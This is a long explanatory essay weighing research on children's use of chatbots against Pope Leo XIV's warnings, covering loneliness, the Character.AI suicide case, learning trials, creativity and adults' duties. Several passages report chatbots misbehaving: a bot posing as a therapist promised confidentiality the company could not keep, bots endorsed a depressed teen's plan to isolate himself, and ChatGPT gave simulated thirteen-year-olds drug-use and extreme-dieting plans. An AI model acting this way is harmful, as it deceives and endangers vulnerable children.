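The trials on loneliness and relationships studied adults, some in their first months at university. No published trial seems to have assigned children under thirteen to use a companion chatbot, or to stop using one, and then measured how they got on with others. Nagata and colleagues found that most research on adolescents consists of one-time surveys. One such study linked children's use of generative AI with aggression, attention problems and strong emotional reactions. Aggression would affect a child's friendships, but the school example applies here too.

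Results from adults could understate or overstate the effects on children. A forty-year-old who talks to ChatGPT for a month already knows how to apologise and is unlikely to forget, but a seven-year-old is still learning, so the same month might matter more. On the other hand, most seven-year-olds have to spend all day with other children, which may give them more protection than an adult who works alone at home has. Researchers at Drexel University (2026) found that some teenagers feared their attachments to companion chatbots were becoming unhealthy and affecting their lives offline.

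A trial that took chatbots away from children would be easier to defend than one that gave lonely nine-year-olds an affectionate chatbot for a year, which would be hard to justify. Researchers could adapt the design that Zhao and colleagues used and ask families who already have chatbots at home to give them up for a term, choosing at random which families start first. Before and after, the children's classmates would name their friends, and teachers who didn't know which families had stopped would report on quarrels. This would test Leo's claim far more directly than another survey of loneliness.

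### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

The gravest evidence comes from individual cases. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming deeply involved with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character called Daenerys. His mother, Megan Garcia, said he became secretive and isolated over a period of months, according to Rome Reports' *Mother of teen urged to suicide by AI bot finds strength* (2025). *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) describes his relationship with the chatbot as sexual and romantic.

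Garcia sued Character.AI later in 2024, arguing that the company was responsible for her son's death. Other families followed, including that of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old girl in Colorado. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT before his death. His case involved a general-purpose assistant, not a product sold as a companion. On 16 September 2025 Garcia testified before the US Senate with two other parents.

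Two months later she attended a Vatican conference in Rome on the dignity of children in the age of AI, according to the Italian news agency 9Colonne. Leo received the participants on 13 November, according to *Pope calls for greater vigilance over children's access to AI*, a report on the US bishops' website. Lamb writes in *Pope Leo warns of ‘overly affectionate’ AI chatbots* that Leo met her at the end of 2025, probably on that occasion. The meeting may well have influenced his January message, though Lamb does not report that it did.

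By then Character.AI had announced a ban on users under 18, according to *Pope Leo Confronts AI That Lured Teen to Suicide*, an article in Letters from Leo, a newsletter about the Pope. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits from several families, including Garcia's, according to the American radio station WIBC. Lawmakers also responded with new rules for companion chatbots.

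Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its users' accounts and conversations up for sale. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that 42 state attorneys general were trying to stop the sale. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) described a test by consumer groups in which one of the company's chatbots, posing as a therapist, promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me". The chatbot could not keep that promise because the company held the records.

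On 2 December, Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that $24.7 million of this was cash. Character.AI said that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The sale still needed court approval in early December.

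### What these cases can prove

The lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether Character.AI caused his death. Saved conversations can still show what a chatbot wrote to a child. A single conversation in which the chatbot encouraged a child to harm himself would prove that the company's safeguards had failed, no matter how many other children used it safely.

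The cases can't show how often such things happen. About two thirds of American teenagers use chatbots, so many of those who die by suicide will have used one, whether or not it contributed. Garcia noticed her son withdrawing from family and friends. A relationship with a chatbot can cause such withdrawal, but it is also a common sign of depression. Nagata and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not show that chatbots directly cause suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

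The trials can't rule out such harm either. If a chatbot contributed to the death of one user in 100,000, a trial with 1,000 people would almost certainly miss it. A small average effect on loneliness therefore doesn't refute Garcia. Her son's death, however, is not evidence that an ordinary child who chats with a bot about football is losing the ability to make friends.

Other research suggests that dangerous replies extend beyond a few famous cases. In a survey of 3,466 American adolescents that Nagata and colleagues cite, 14.7 per cent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and younger adolescents reported this more often. Some may have misread a reply or answered as a joke, but the result would be serious even if only a fraction of the reports were accurate. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes tests in which chatbots responded better than before to direct statements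 about suicide. In another test, with an invented 13-year-old user, 44 per cent of responses were harmful.

The review by Nagata and colleagues reports a test of how companion and emotional-support chatbots responded to a depressed adolescent who planned to withdraw from other people and talk only to AI companions. Ninety per cent of the chatbots supported the plan.

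## Whether an "oracle" dulls thinking and creativity

Leo's letter also tells adults not to let children believe that a chatbot is an "oracle of all knowledge". In Pew's survey, more than four times as many American teenagers had used a chatbot for schoolwork as for emotional support. If Leo is right that this belief is harmful, it may harm more children than seeing chatbots as friends does. This harm is also easier to study, and researchers have run several large trials in ordinary schools.

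### What makes a source an oracle

An oracle is a source of answers that people do not question. Ancient Greeks travelled to Delphi to consult Apollo's priestess, who gave no reasons. In Herodotus's account, King Croesus of Lydia asked whether he should attack Persia and was told that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked without asking which empire the priestess meant, and the answer proved correct when he destroyed his own.

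When Socrates heard that the priestess at Delphi had declared nobody wiser than he was, he questioned people in Athens who had a reputation for wisdom, to find out what she could have meant. So whether an oracle dulls thinking depends partly on the person who consults it.

An encyclopedia gives answers too, but a child has to find the right passage and put it in her own words, and she can often see where the information came from. A teacher knows most of the answers but often holds them back so that the child learns to manage alone. A calculator is closer to an oracle, since hardly anyone checks its answers, but it only does arithmetic, and the child must first decide whether to multiply or divide.

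A chatbot can fill all three roles. It can list sources, ask a child what she has tried, or answer the questions on a worksheet from a photograph. It becomes an oracle when she accepts the answer without thinking further.

### The GPS that took Leo the wrong way

In his January message, Leo XIV listed the "oracle" of all advice separately from the source of all knowledge, but in the letter to *Popotus* he combined them. The translation in Catholic News Service's *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says* (2026) has "a dispenser of all information" instead of a source of knowledge, which sounds less grand and closer to what a pupil filling in a worksheet wants.

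Leo was concerned that AI systems present "statistical probability as knowledge", so they offer approximations of the truth and sometimes "outright delusions". He was also concerned that people who avoid the effort of thinking for themselves will think less well in the long run. Eliminating chatbots' mistakes would resolve the first concern but make the second more serious, because children would have even less reason to work anything out.

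Leo told children a story that combines both worries. At the Vatican summer camp in June, a girl named Michela asked him for a secret from his travels. According to the Vatican transcript, he recalled that people used to study a road map before driving from Rome to Naples, but now everyone switches on the GPS. GPS had sent him down wrong roads in Italy, elsewhere in Europe, in Peru and once in the United States, and left him stuck. He told the children that it is much better to learn to think for themselves, and that he doesn't need the phone if his brain works. He said that someone who has prepared can always find a solution.

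The story is persuasive because the GPS was wrong. If it had taken him to Naples every time, the children might reasonably have asked why anyone should bother with maps. Plenty of people have forgotten how to read a map and are not much worse off, since little else depends on that skill. But a child who never learns fractions will struggle with algebra. Whether an oracle that is always right harms her depends on what she would have learned by finding the answer herself.

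### When the answers are usually right

Leo's worry about mistakes was more convincing in 2023 than it is now. The strongest models of late 2026 solve research problems in mathematics and physics, and they rarely make mistakes on a ten-year-old's homework. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) cites tests in which two older Chinese models answered about 90 per cent of school questions correctly. A girl who asks a current chatbot when a battle took place will usually get the right date, and the chatbot is probably more reliable than her father.

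Mistakes still matter when nobody has given the chatbot the information it needs, such as Ada's side of the quarrel with Nora or what their teacher meant by "a short project". Some children also use cheap or outdated models, or talking toys that mishear them.

Other questions have no agreed answer, such as whether it is wrong to eat animals or what happens after death. A child who treats a chatbot's fluent paragraph as the final answer may learn less than one who finds out that her parents disagree. Leo presumably cares most about these questions, and better models won't remove the problem.

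Children may also be bad at noticing errors. *Evidence, trust, and objectivity with generative AI*, a study of trainee science teachers, notes that fluent answers can hide unjustified claims and that people in a hurry may check less. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* suggests that this risk is greater for primary-school pupils, who are still learning to judge their own understanding. That is plausible, but the paper did not measure it.

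Judging by the answers Langer and colleagues got about their SmartBot, most children probably don't think chatbots are infallible oracles. But a boy who wants to go out and play might still let a chatbot do his homework if he thinks its answers are good enough to hand in.

### Right answers and lost practice

Psychologists call handing a mental task to a tool cognitive offloading. Writing a shopping list is an everyday example, and usually a sensible one. A calculator lets a student concentrate on the physics in a physics lesson, but in a lesson on long division it does the task she is there to learn.

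Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, describe the trade-off with a simple model in which reading adds to a student's knowledge, and writing adds to her knowledge and improves her essay. If she uses AI as a tutor, she learns more from each minute of reading, because she can ask about whatever she doesn't follow. If the AI writes the essay, her effort no longer improves it, so she has less reason to read or write carefully and learns less. She can therefore hand in excellent homework and still do poorly on exams.

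Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found roughly this among nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In 90-minute sessions, pupils practised mathematics problems with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, a guarded tutor that gave teacher-designed hints, or only their books and notes. They then took an exam without help. Compared with pupils who had no AI, those with the plain chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice but 17 per cent lower in the exam. Those with the guarded tutor scored 127 per cent higher in practice and about the same in the exam.

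The guarded tutor prevented the harm, but as *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out, this isn't evidence that pupils learned more with it. They did more than twice as well in practice as classmates with a textbook, but knew no more than those classmates at the end. The plain chatbot also made mistakes, while the guarded one had the correct solutions in its instructions, so the hints may not be the only reason for the difference between the two.

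Strömberg and colleagues followed pupils for much longer, using 30 months of records for 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. They asked the pupils when they had started using AI, then compared the change in users' marks after that point with the change over the same months among pupils who never started. After six months of AI use, homework scores were 18 per cent higher and pupils finished an assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64, but their marks in monthly closed-book exams were 20 per cent lower.

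Wrong answers can't be the main reason for the losses, since the homework got better. The losses were concentrated among the four in five AI users who finished their homework unusually fast, presumably by copying. AI users who spent as long on homework as other pupils got about the same exam results. This supports Leo's point about effort and suggests that using a chatbot need not do harm if a child still does the work.

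The exam losses are large enough to raise some suspicion. The researchers convert them to roughly 0.7 standard deviations in a single subject, while Contractor and Reyes cite a median effect of 0.10 across 747 trials of educational programmes. Nobody assigned these pupils to use AI, so if a boy lost interest in school and started copying his homework and failing exams in the same month, the study would count his poor marks as an effect of AI. Still, the losses grew over time, as one would expect if each month's gaps made the next month's lessons harder. They were also greater for lower-secondary pupils than for older ones, which is a concern for younger children if the effect is real.

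Exam marks are a narrow measure of what Leo calls intellect, which surely includes the patience to stay with a difficult problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) comes closer to measuring that patience. Participants who had asked an AI for direct answers later solved fewer problems by themselves and skipped more, even compared with their own results at the start. Those who had asked for hints or clarification showed no such decline. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been losing interest anyway.

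A chatbot that reasons better may not help students learn more. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combined results from studies of university students, found no significant difference in learning between older and newer versions of ChatGPT, even though the newer versions reason better.

### Three trials that disagree

Three randomized trials reported in 2026 seem to contradict each other. *Teaching with Gemini*, by Google and Fab AI, found large gains for pupils in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, found small gains in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, found that grades fell at the University of Maryland.

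| | Google and Fab AI | Oreopoulos and Low | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 1,763 pupils aged 13 and over | Middle-school pupils behind in mathematics | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Teacher's part | Planned and led each lesson with AI | Supervised individual practice | Chose the course materials the AI could draw on |
| What the AI gave | Mostly questions, rarely solutions | Hints, not answers | Direct answers in most courses |
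| How much learners used it | 69% for at least 12 hours | Typically on a third of practice days | About 15% used it at all |
| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 in eight weeks | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 in final grades |

In Sierra Leone, the researchers randomly chose which of 48 mathematics classes would use Google's Gemini for half their lessons. The teacher introduced a topic, pairs of pupils worked on it with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had found. The gain would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) also reports that the share of questions in which pupils only asked for a solution fell from 25 to 10 per cent during the trial. That share should have risen if the chatbot had been making these pupils lazier.

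Google was testing its own product, although an outside organisation wrote and ran the mathematics tests. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. The other classes had ordinary lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of Gemini from the effects of using devices or working in pairs. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most.

The Tennessee trial ran for two years in 18 schools. Pupils practised on Khan Academy, a learning website, with an AI tutor called Khanmigo one click away. Their gains were about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI. Nearly all of them tried Khanmigo, but they wrote to it in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and only one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The chatbot would not simply give them the answers, and some tried to talk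 it into doing so, according to the education news site Chalkbeat. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could use the technology as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way".

The fall in grades at Maryland is harder to believe. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only 15 per cent of students used the tutor. If it harmed only those students, their grades would have had to fall by about two and a half standard deviations on average, enough to take a student from the middle of the class almost to the bottom. Some of the harm could have been indirect, for instance if instructors relied on the tutor and did less themselves. But the researchers assigned only 30 instructors, so a few strict markers in the AI group could also have lowered the average.

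Another university trial had the opposite result. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students, whose instructors designed AI tools for their own classes instead of using a standard tool.

### Age, teachers and hints

Age alone doesn't explain why the results differ, since some trials with adults found gains and others losses. Among children, the Chinese study found greater losses for younger secondary pupils, but *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated analysis of 37 studies of AI and mathematics, found moderate evidence of larger gains in primary education. Both findings can be true if primary pupils in experiments mostly use AI in lessons, while thirteen-year-olds in ordinary life use it alone at home.

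The teacher's role seems to matter more. *LLAMA LIMA* reports an average gain of 0.52 standard deviations and strong evidence of larger gains when AI supplements a teacher's instruction. In British secondary schools, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) found that human tutors supervising an AI helped pupils correct their mistakes at least as well as human tutors working alone. But the trials may overstate AI's benefits, because many are short and some have high dropout. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), pupils revising for science exams in England gained 0.33 standard deviations with an AI tutor, but almost a third of those who took the first test did not take the second.

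Hints are usually better for learning than answers. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers steered people towards learning from an AI instead of having it do the work, and this raised later scores in four. In Chile, Gallegos gave university students guidance on using an AI assistant to learn, and their exam results improved by 0.21 standard deviations. But the Tennessee trial shows that a hint-only tutor is of little use to children who don't want hints.

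Making students struggle alone first isn't always best either. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) compared university students who could use an AI tutor at any time with others who first had to read the textbook alone. Those with free access learned more, also by 0.21 standard deviations. This is hard to reconcile with the view that effort is valuable in itself. But these adults were preparing for an exam with money at stake, which gave them a reason to understand the answers that a twelve-year-old with a worksheet due tomorrow may not have.

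Leo's January message warns about machines that simulate human faces and voices, but these features may help get children to use a tutor well. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an AI tutor called Goblins that 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona could use. Those who solved at least two problems a week with it did better in mathematics by 0.11 standard deviations, though they may simply have been keener. Half the pupils used it that much, and the researcher Jing Liu thinks they did so because they could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher.

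### Creativity with and without a chatbot

Exam scores are a poor measure of creativity. Psychologists often test it by asking people to think of as many uses as they can for a familiar object, such as a brick. They count the ideas and the different kinds of idea, and score each idea for originality by how few other people thought of it. These tests measure how readily someone comes up with ideas, but not whether they can tell a good idea from a bad one or finish a story.

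Originality in this sense depends on the rest of the group. Suppose thirty children ask the same chatbot for a story about a lost dog, and twelve of them hand in one where a lighthouse keeper finds the dog. Each story may be better than the child would have written alone, but the class has produced fewer different ideas.

In an experiment that Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024, about 300 adults wrote very short stories, some of them with ideas from GPT-4. Judges rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, especially when the writers were not very creative, but those stories also resembled each other more. In 2025 Lennart Meincke and colleagues reported a similar loss of variety when people brainstormed with ChatGPT. Participants had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, and nine of those who used ChatGPT independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

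Contractor and Reyes found no such effect among their 211 undergraduates, who had 35 minutes to learn about a technical subject and write an essay, with or without AI. The essays written with AI were better but no more alike. The researchers suggest this is because essay questions allow many good answers, but that seems doubtful, since a story is at least as open-ended as an essay on carbon capture. A more likely reason is that most of the students used AI to explain things rather than to supply ideas. The students had also all received the same introductory text, so even the essays written without AI were very similar.

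None of this shows that AI numbs creativity, because these people had AI available, or had just used it, when they wrote. Leo's claim is about what happens to the person, so it has to be tested later, when people work without the chatbot. Contractor and Reyes asked their students to write another essay unaided a week later. The AI group's essays were still somewhat better overall, but the few students who had let AI do the work, probably fewer than ten, had lost their large advantage. However, the graders were judging the quality of essays on technical subjects, which is quite different from judging imagination.

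Harsh Kumar and colleagues tested creative thinking more directly in 2025, in experiments with about 1,100 adults. People did better on creative tasks with a language model's help, but when they later worked alone, they did no better than people who had never had help, and in some cases did worse. This fits Leo's warning, but the experiments covered only a single sitting, so they don't show whether the effect lasts long enough to worry a parent.

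No large trial seems to have measured children's creativity before and after months of using chatbots. Children might be more vulnerable than adults, since they have fewer ideas of their own to draw on and are still finding out what they like. But they have long borrowed plots from films and each other, and many grow out of it.

Part of Leo's objection doesn't depend on measurements. In January he compared giving up one's creativity to burying one's talents, as in the parable of the servant who hides his master's money in the ground instead of using it. He also complained of "unthought thoughts" and of products made without love. A nine-year-old's story about a dragon is worth writing, even if it isn't good, because she decides what the dragon wants. If a chatbot decides that for her, a better story doesn't make up for what she loses.

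A chatbot can also leave those decisions to the child, as it did with the children who designed their own talking toys. Xiao and colleagues didn't test whether this made them more creative, but the children did some of the inventing themselves.

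## What safeguarding childhood asks of adults

Leo ends the letter to *Popotus* by asking adults to safeguard childhood and to guide children as they grow. Safeguarding a child means keeping harm away from her, whether or not she understands the danger, while guiding her means helping her learn to deal with it herself. A fence around a swimming pool protects a two-year-old who knows nothing about water, but adults have to let a child into the pool to teach her to swim.

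A ban on chatbots protects a nine-year-old from their flattery, but it doesn't teach her to recognize it, and she may meet her first AI companion at eighteen with no practice. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, made a similar argument in October 2025 when he vetoed a bill on companion chatbots. He feared that its restrictions were broad enough to amount to a ban for minors, and he thought that keeping young people away from AI would not prepare them for a world full of it.

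That argument is only partly right, because children learn about many dangers without facing them. Adults teach twelve-year-olds to refuse cigarettes without giving them any. A teacher can put a chatbot on the classroom screen, have the class ask whether it loves them, and discuss the answer, without any pupil needing an account. Still, children learn nothing from a ban alone, so adults who impose one have to teach them some other way.

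### What Leo has said about protecting the young

Leo's concern with both duties goes back to his first weeks as pope. In *Message of Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Second Annual Conference*, Leo XIV (2025) told a Rome meeting on AI and corporate governance that he worried about young people's "intellectual and neurological development". He cited no brain research, and hardly any exists on children and chatbots. He wrote that no generation had ever had such quick access to information, but that nobody should confuse access to data with intelligence.

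His remedy was an "intergenerational apprenticeship", in which older people help younger ones to bring truth into their moral and spiritual lives. Leo was thinking of judgement rather than technical skill. Many fourteen-year-olds understand chatbots better than their parents do, but a mother who has never opened ChatGPT may still know a good deal about flatterers.

Pope Leo XIV spoke on 13 November 2025 to a conference on the dignity of children in the age of AI. Telefono Azzurro, an Italian children's hotline, sponsored the conference, according to the US bishops' conference (USCCB). In the Holy See Press Office's text, *Audience with participants in the Conference “The Dignity of Children and Adolescents”* (2025), Leo asks governments to update data protection laws and promote ethical standards for AI. He says policies are not enough without "daily, ongoing educational efforts" by adults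 who have themselves been trained.

He warned there of "premature, unlimited and unsupervised digital access". The adjectives suggest a minimum age, a time limit and adult supervision, respectively. He added that minors need support through "taking part in the discovery of such risks". The English is slightly unclear about whether adults or children do the discovering, but he evidently wanted more than a list of prohibitions.

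World Children's Day, which the Vatican had planned for Rome from 25 to 27 September 2026, would have been a natural occasion for Leo to return to the subject. The responsible Vatican department, the Dicastery for Laity, Family and Life, cancelled it on 27 March, five days after *Avvenire* published the letter (*World Children's Day*, 2026). Leo had dissolved the organising commission about six weeks earlier, according to *Vatican cancels 2026 World Children's Day* (Cardiel, 2026). The department left such initiatives to dioceses and parishes, and called families the proper place for a child's growth.

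Leo spent those days in France, according to the programme in the Holy See Press Office's *Apostolic Journey of Pope Leo XIV to France*. On 25 September he spoke in Paris at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. He reminded the delegates that Catholic communities had been opening schools for centuries (Leo XIV, *Viaggio Apostolico in Francia*, 2026). According to a Hungarian report, Gondola's *XIV.Leó pápa a fiatalok megóvását szorgalmazta a mesterséges intelligenciával szemben* (2026), he asked the international community to pay special attention to protecting children and young people. He said new technologies should support their development and education and preserve their freedom to think and weigh things up.

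### The encyclical on education and families

The Vatican published *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo's first encyclical, on 25 May 2026. The letter gives adults a duty to safeguard children, and its subtitle, *On safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence*, extends that duty to everyone. Children appear mainly in the fourth of its five chapters, which covers truth, work and freedom. There, Leo treats education as part of the search for truth.

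Leo admits that technology has shown "just how unprepared we are on the educational level". Education takes time, he writes, and answers that come too easily may extinguish the desire to ask questions. Teaching people about AI therefore includes teaching them when not to use it. He cites Plato, who compared learning through discussion to striking flints until they spark. Guiding children this way is more demanding than showing them how to write good prompts.

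In paragraph 141, Leo writes that psychological and psychiatric research increasingly documents harm to sleep, attention, emotions and relationships from early, unsupervised use of devices and social media. He also mentions grooming, blackmail and AI tools that manipulate images. The evidence is more contested than he suggests. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, found that research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. The studies Leo has in mind concern phones and social media rather than chatbots, so they give grounds for caution about chatbots but not for any particular rule.

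In the next paragraph he comes closest to practical policy. He writes that parents on their own can hardly resist business models that profit from attention, so lawmakers, schools and families need to form an alliance. He considers it appropriate for legislators to set age limits, though he names no age, and to hold companies accountable "rather than shifting the whole burden of control onto families". He also wants children to learn to recognise manipulation.

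In paragraph 170, Leo writes that many platforms and services are designed to capture people's time by exploiting their weaknesses, and that those who design or finance them bear "a moral responsibility that cannot be ignored". It is unusual to include financiers. The responsibility would fall even on an investor who has never seen the product but asks every quarter why teenagers are spending less time on it. Leo's answer is both to protect minors and to teach "digital sobriety", the ability to use technology in moderation.

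Much of the text between these passages is about wages, unemployment and the economy. Leo goes on to argue that insecure work weakens families, and that parents and children need a balance of work and rest. A father who works evening shifts can't sit beside his daughter while she uses a chatbot. If safeguarding childhood depends on parents being present, employers affect it too, although neither the letter nor most advice for parents mentions them.

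Leo XIV also writes that in some regions, children and adolescents work in dangerous conditions, crushing materials that contain rare earths for electronic devices. A company could protect its young users very well and still depend on this child labour.

### Dividing the work

Subsidiarity is the Catholic principle that larger bodies should support families and local groups without taking over their role. Pius XI gave it its classic form in 1931, when governments were absorbing more of social life. Leo writes in paragraph 70 that decisions should be made as close as possible to the people they affect. But he insists that the principle does not excuse the state from acting, because families sometimes cannot do their part without public help.

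Leo's main addition, in paragraph 71, is that large technology companies, not the state, are the highest level in the digital world and set the conditions under which other people live. Subsidiarity therefore limits companies as well as governments. Companies should accept independent checks, explain their algorithms and give people a means of redress. One could go further than Leo does here. If a company's chatbot consoles a child every night, a very large organization has taken over something that belongs to her family and friends, which subsidiarity was meant to prevent.

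The encyclical opens with the example of Nehemiah, an official who led the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls after the exile by giving each family a section to repair. He coordinated the work and dealt with its opponents. If adults shared responsibility for children's use of chatbots in the same way, parents would decide what suits their own child and talk with her about it. Schools would teach what many parents can't, companies would make products that don't undermine parents, and states would set rules that no single family could enforce.

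Some people object that this is too generous to the companies. They argue that the companies profit, so the duty is theirs, and that talk of shared responsibility lets them pass it to tired parents. Leo accepts much of this when he rejects putting the whole burden on families. But a company can do only part of the job. It can stop a chatbot from telling a girl that it missed her all weekend, but it takes an adult who knows her to notice that she has stopped mentioning her best friend and ask her why.

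Asking companies to do too much also carries a risk. A service that monitors a boy's conversations, judges when he is in distress and decides whether to tell his mother may save his life, but it also gives a company a role that used to belong to a teacher or an aunt. That is probably worth accepting in an emergency, but it is harder to justify as the normal way for parents to learn how their son is doing.

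### Parents

Many parents don't know how much their children use chatbots. In Pew's autumn 2025 survey, 64 per cent of American teenagers said they used them, but only about half of parents thought their own teenager did. In the British survey by Internet Matters, 62 per cent of parents worried about the accuracy of what AI tells children, but only 34 per cent had talked with their child about how to judge it.

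Parents may find a child's friendship with a chatbot particularly hard to supervise because so little of it is visible to them. They may meet a human friend at the door or get a call from the friend's mother, but a chatbot leaves a list of conversations that the child can delete, in an app she may also use for math homework. Insisting on reading every conversation seems reasonable with a seven-year-old. A fifteen-year-old, however, may have written about her parents, and if they treat her badly, her safety could depend on their not reading it. Even if they treat her well, she would probably just learn to use a different app.

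Researchers who study children and media call the ways parents manage children's media use "mediation", and usually distinguish setting rules, talking about what a child sees or does, and using the technology together. Sonia Livingstone and colleagues surveyed about 6,400 parents of children aged 6 to 14 in eight European countries, and reported in 2017 that children under strict limits faced fewer online risks but also had fewer opportunities to learn. Children whose parents mostly encouraged and discussed their online activities had more of both. These findings illustrate the conflict between protection and guidance, but a survey can't show whether the parenting or the outcomes came first. Parents may set stricter rules because a child has already been in trouble.

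No published trial seems to have tested rules or conversations about chatbots in particular. It might be worth testing a conversation that uses the chatbot itself. Nora, whose friend Ada sat with someone else at lunch, could describe the quarrel to a chatbot, then start a new chat with her father beside her and describe it as if she were Ada. If the chatbot takes her side both times, she will see for herself that its agreement means little. A candid chatbot would ask for the other side instead, which would prevent the demonstration but wouldn't be a bad result.

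The advice of professional bodies fits Leo's letter fairly well:

- The American Psychological Association, in a health advisory of June 2025, asked for safeguards around chatbots that simulate relationships. It noted that adolescents are less likely than adults to question a chatbot's accuracy or intent.
- The American Academy of Pediatrics, in a policy statement of January 2026, moved its emphasis from counting hours to the quality and design of what children use. It also asked more of companies and governments.
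- The Italian Society of Paediatrics recommended in November 2025 that children have no smartphone of their own before thirteen.
- Common Sense Media, a campaigning organisation rather than a medical one, advises against AI companions for anyone under eighteen and against AI toys for children of five and under.

These recommendations rest mostly on expert judgement and research into older media. They are still worth considering, since parents have to decide something this year, but a mother who lets her twelve-year-old son use a chatbot at the kitchen table isn't defying established science.

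Parents also need to know what to look for. Many parents in the experiment by Kim and colleagues preferred the chatbot that claimed to care, perhaps because they saw only kindness in it. A parent who has read Leo's warning might instead check, for example, whether the app claims to have feelings, whether it discourages the child from leaving, and whether it ever suggests talking to someone else.

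### Schools

Schools can teach AI literacy to children whose parents know little about AI or have no time to teach it. AI literacy means knowing how AI systems work, where they fail and whose interests they serve, well enough to use them critically. The European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a draft framework for teaching it in May 2025. The OECD also plans to include media and AI literacy in the 2029 round of PISA, the international tests of fifteen-year-olds. In the Internet Matters survey, 57 per cent of children said they had talked about AI with a teacher or their school, but only 18 per cent had done so more than once.

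Research on teaching students to judge websites suggests that children can learn to question a chatbot's answers. In a 2022 study of 499 American high-school students, Sam Wineburg and colleagues tested six lessons that taught students to leave an unfamiliar page and look up who was behind it, as professional fact-checkers do. Students who took the lessons became better at judging sources than those who followed the usual course. Checking a chatbot is harder in one respect, because an answer may name no source, but the habit of looking elsewhere carries over.

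The evidence on friendship is less encouraging. In a study reported in 2021, Jessica Van Brummelen and colleagues had middle- and high-school students program their own conversational agents in week-long workshops. Afterwards, the students used more computer science language, but they also considered Amazon's Alexa more intelligent and felt closer to it. There was no comparison group, and Alexa was then much simpler than today's chatbots. The study still suggests that a child can learn how the machine works and like it more, perhaps because people grow fond of things they have worked on.

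Lessons might do better if they also dealt with friendship. A teacher could ask a class what sacrifices friends make for each other, and then whether a chatbot could make them. Leo's idea of teaching children when not to use AI suggests a similar approach. Most studies of AI lessons are short and measure what pupils can explain on the last day rather than whom they talk to a month later.

Leo also asks for continuing training for teachers, and for governments to pay for good education where families can't. He writes that schools "are not called to follow the pace of the digital world" but should offer what it can't, such as time together and relationships children can trust. This is partly an argument against buying technology for its own sake. But as the trial in Sierra Leone showed, a teacher can also use a chatbot to get pupils talking to each other.

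### Companies

The strongest chatbots are now somewhat closer to what Leo asks for than when he wrote the letter. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it has stricter limits on content about suicide, self-harm and romance, and study features meant to help pupils learn rather than write their essays for them. It also must not suggest that it has personal feelings. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) likewise lists a ban on romantic language and implied feelings.

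For teenagers, a company has thus adopted something like the plain replies to Nora, which leave out any claim to have missed her. This should make teenagers less likely to mistakenly believe the chatbot is their friend, although it is still just as available.

OpenAI's safeguards also need testing by outsiders. Ortutay recalls research from the previous year in which a watchdog group posed as vulnerable thirteen-year-olds. ChatGPT usually warned them against risky behaviour but then gave them detailed plans for drug use or extreme dieting. Even a company with an excellent policy can have a model that doesn't follow it in a long conversation.

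Safeguards for children depend on knowing which users are children. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically moves users to the teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The system relies on signals such as how long an account has existed and when it is usually active. Such estimates miss some minors and misclassify some adults. If 1,000 of 10,000 users are minors, and a system recognises 90 per cent of them but mistakes 5 per cent of the adults for minors, it will miss 100 children. Of the 1,350 people it moves to the teen version, 450, or a third, will be adults. A stricter setting would catch more children but also misclassify more adults.

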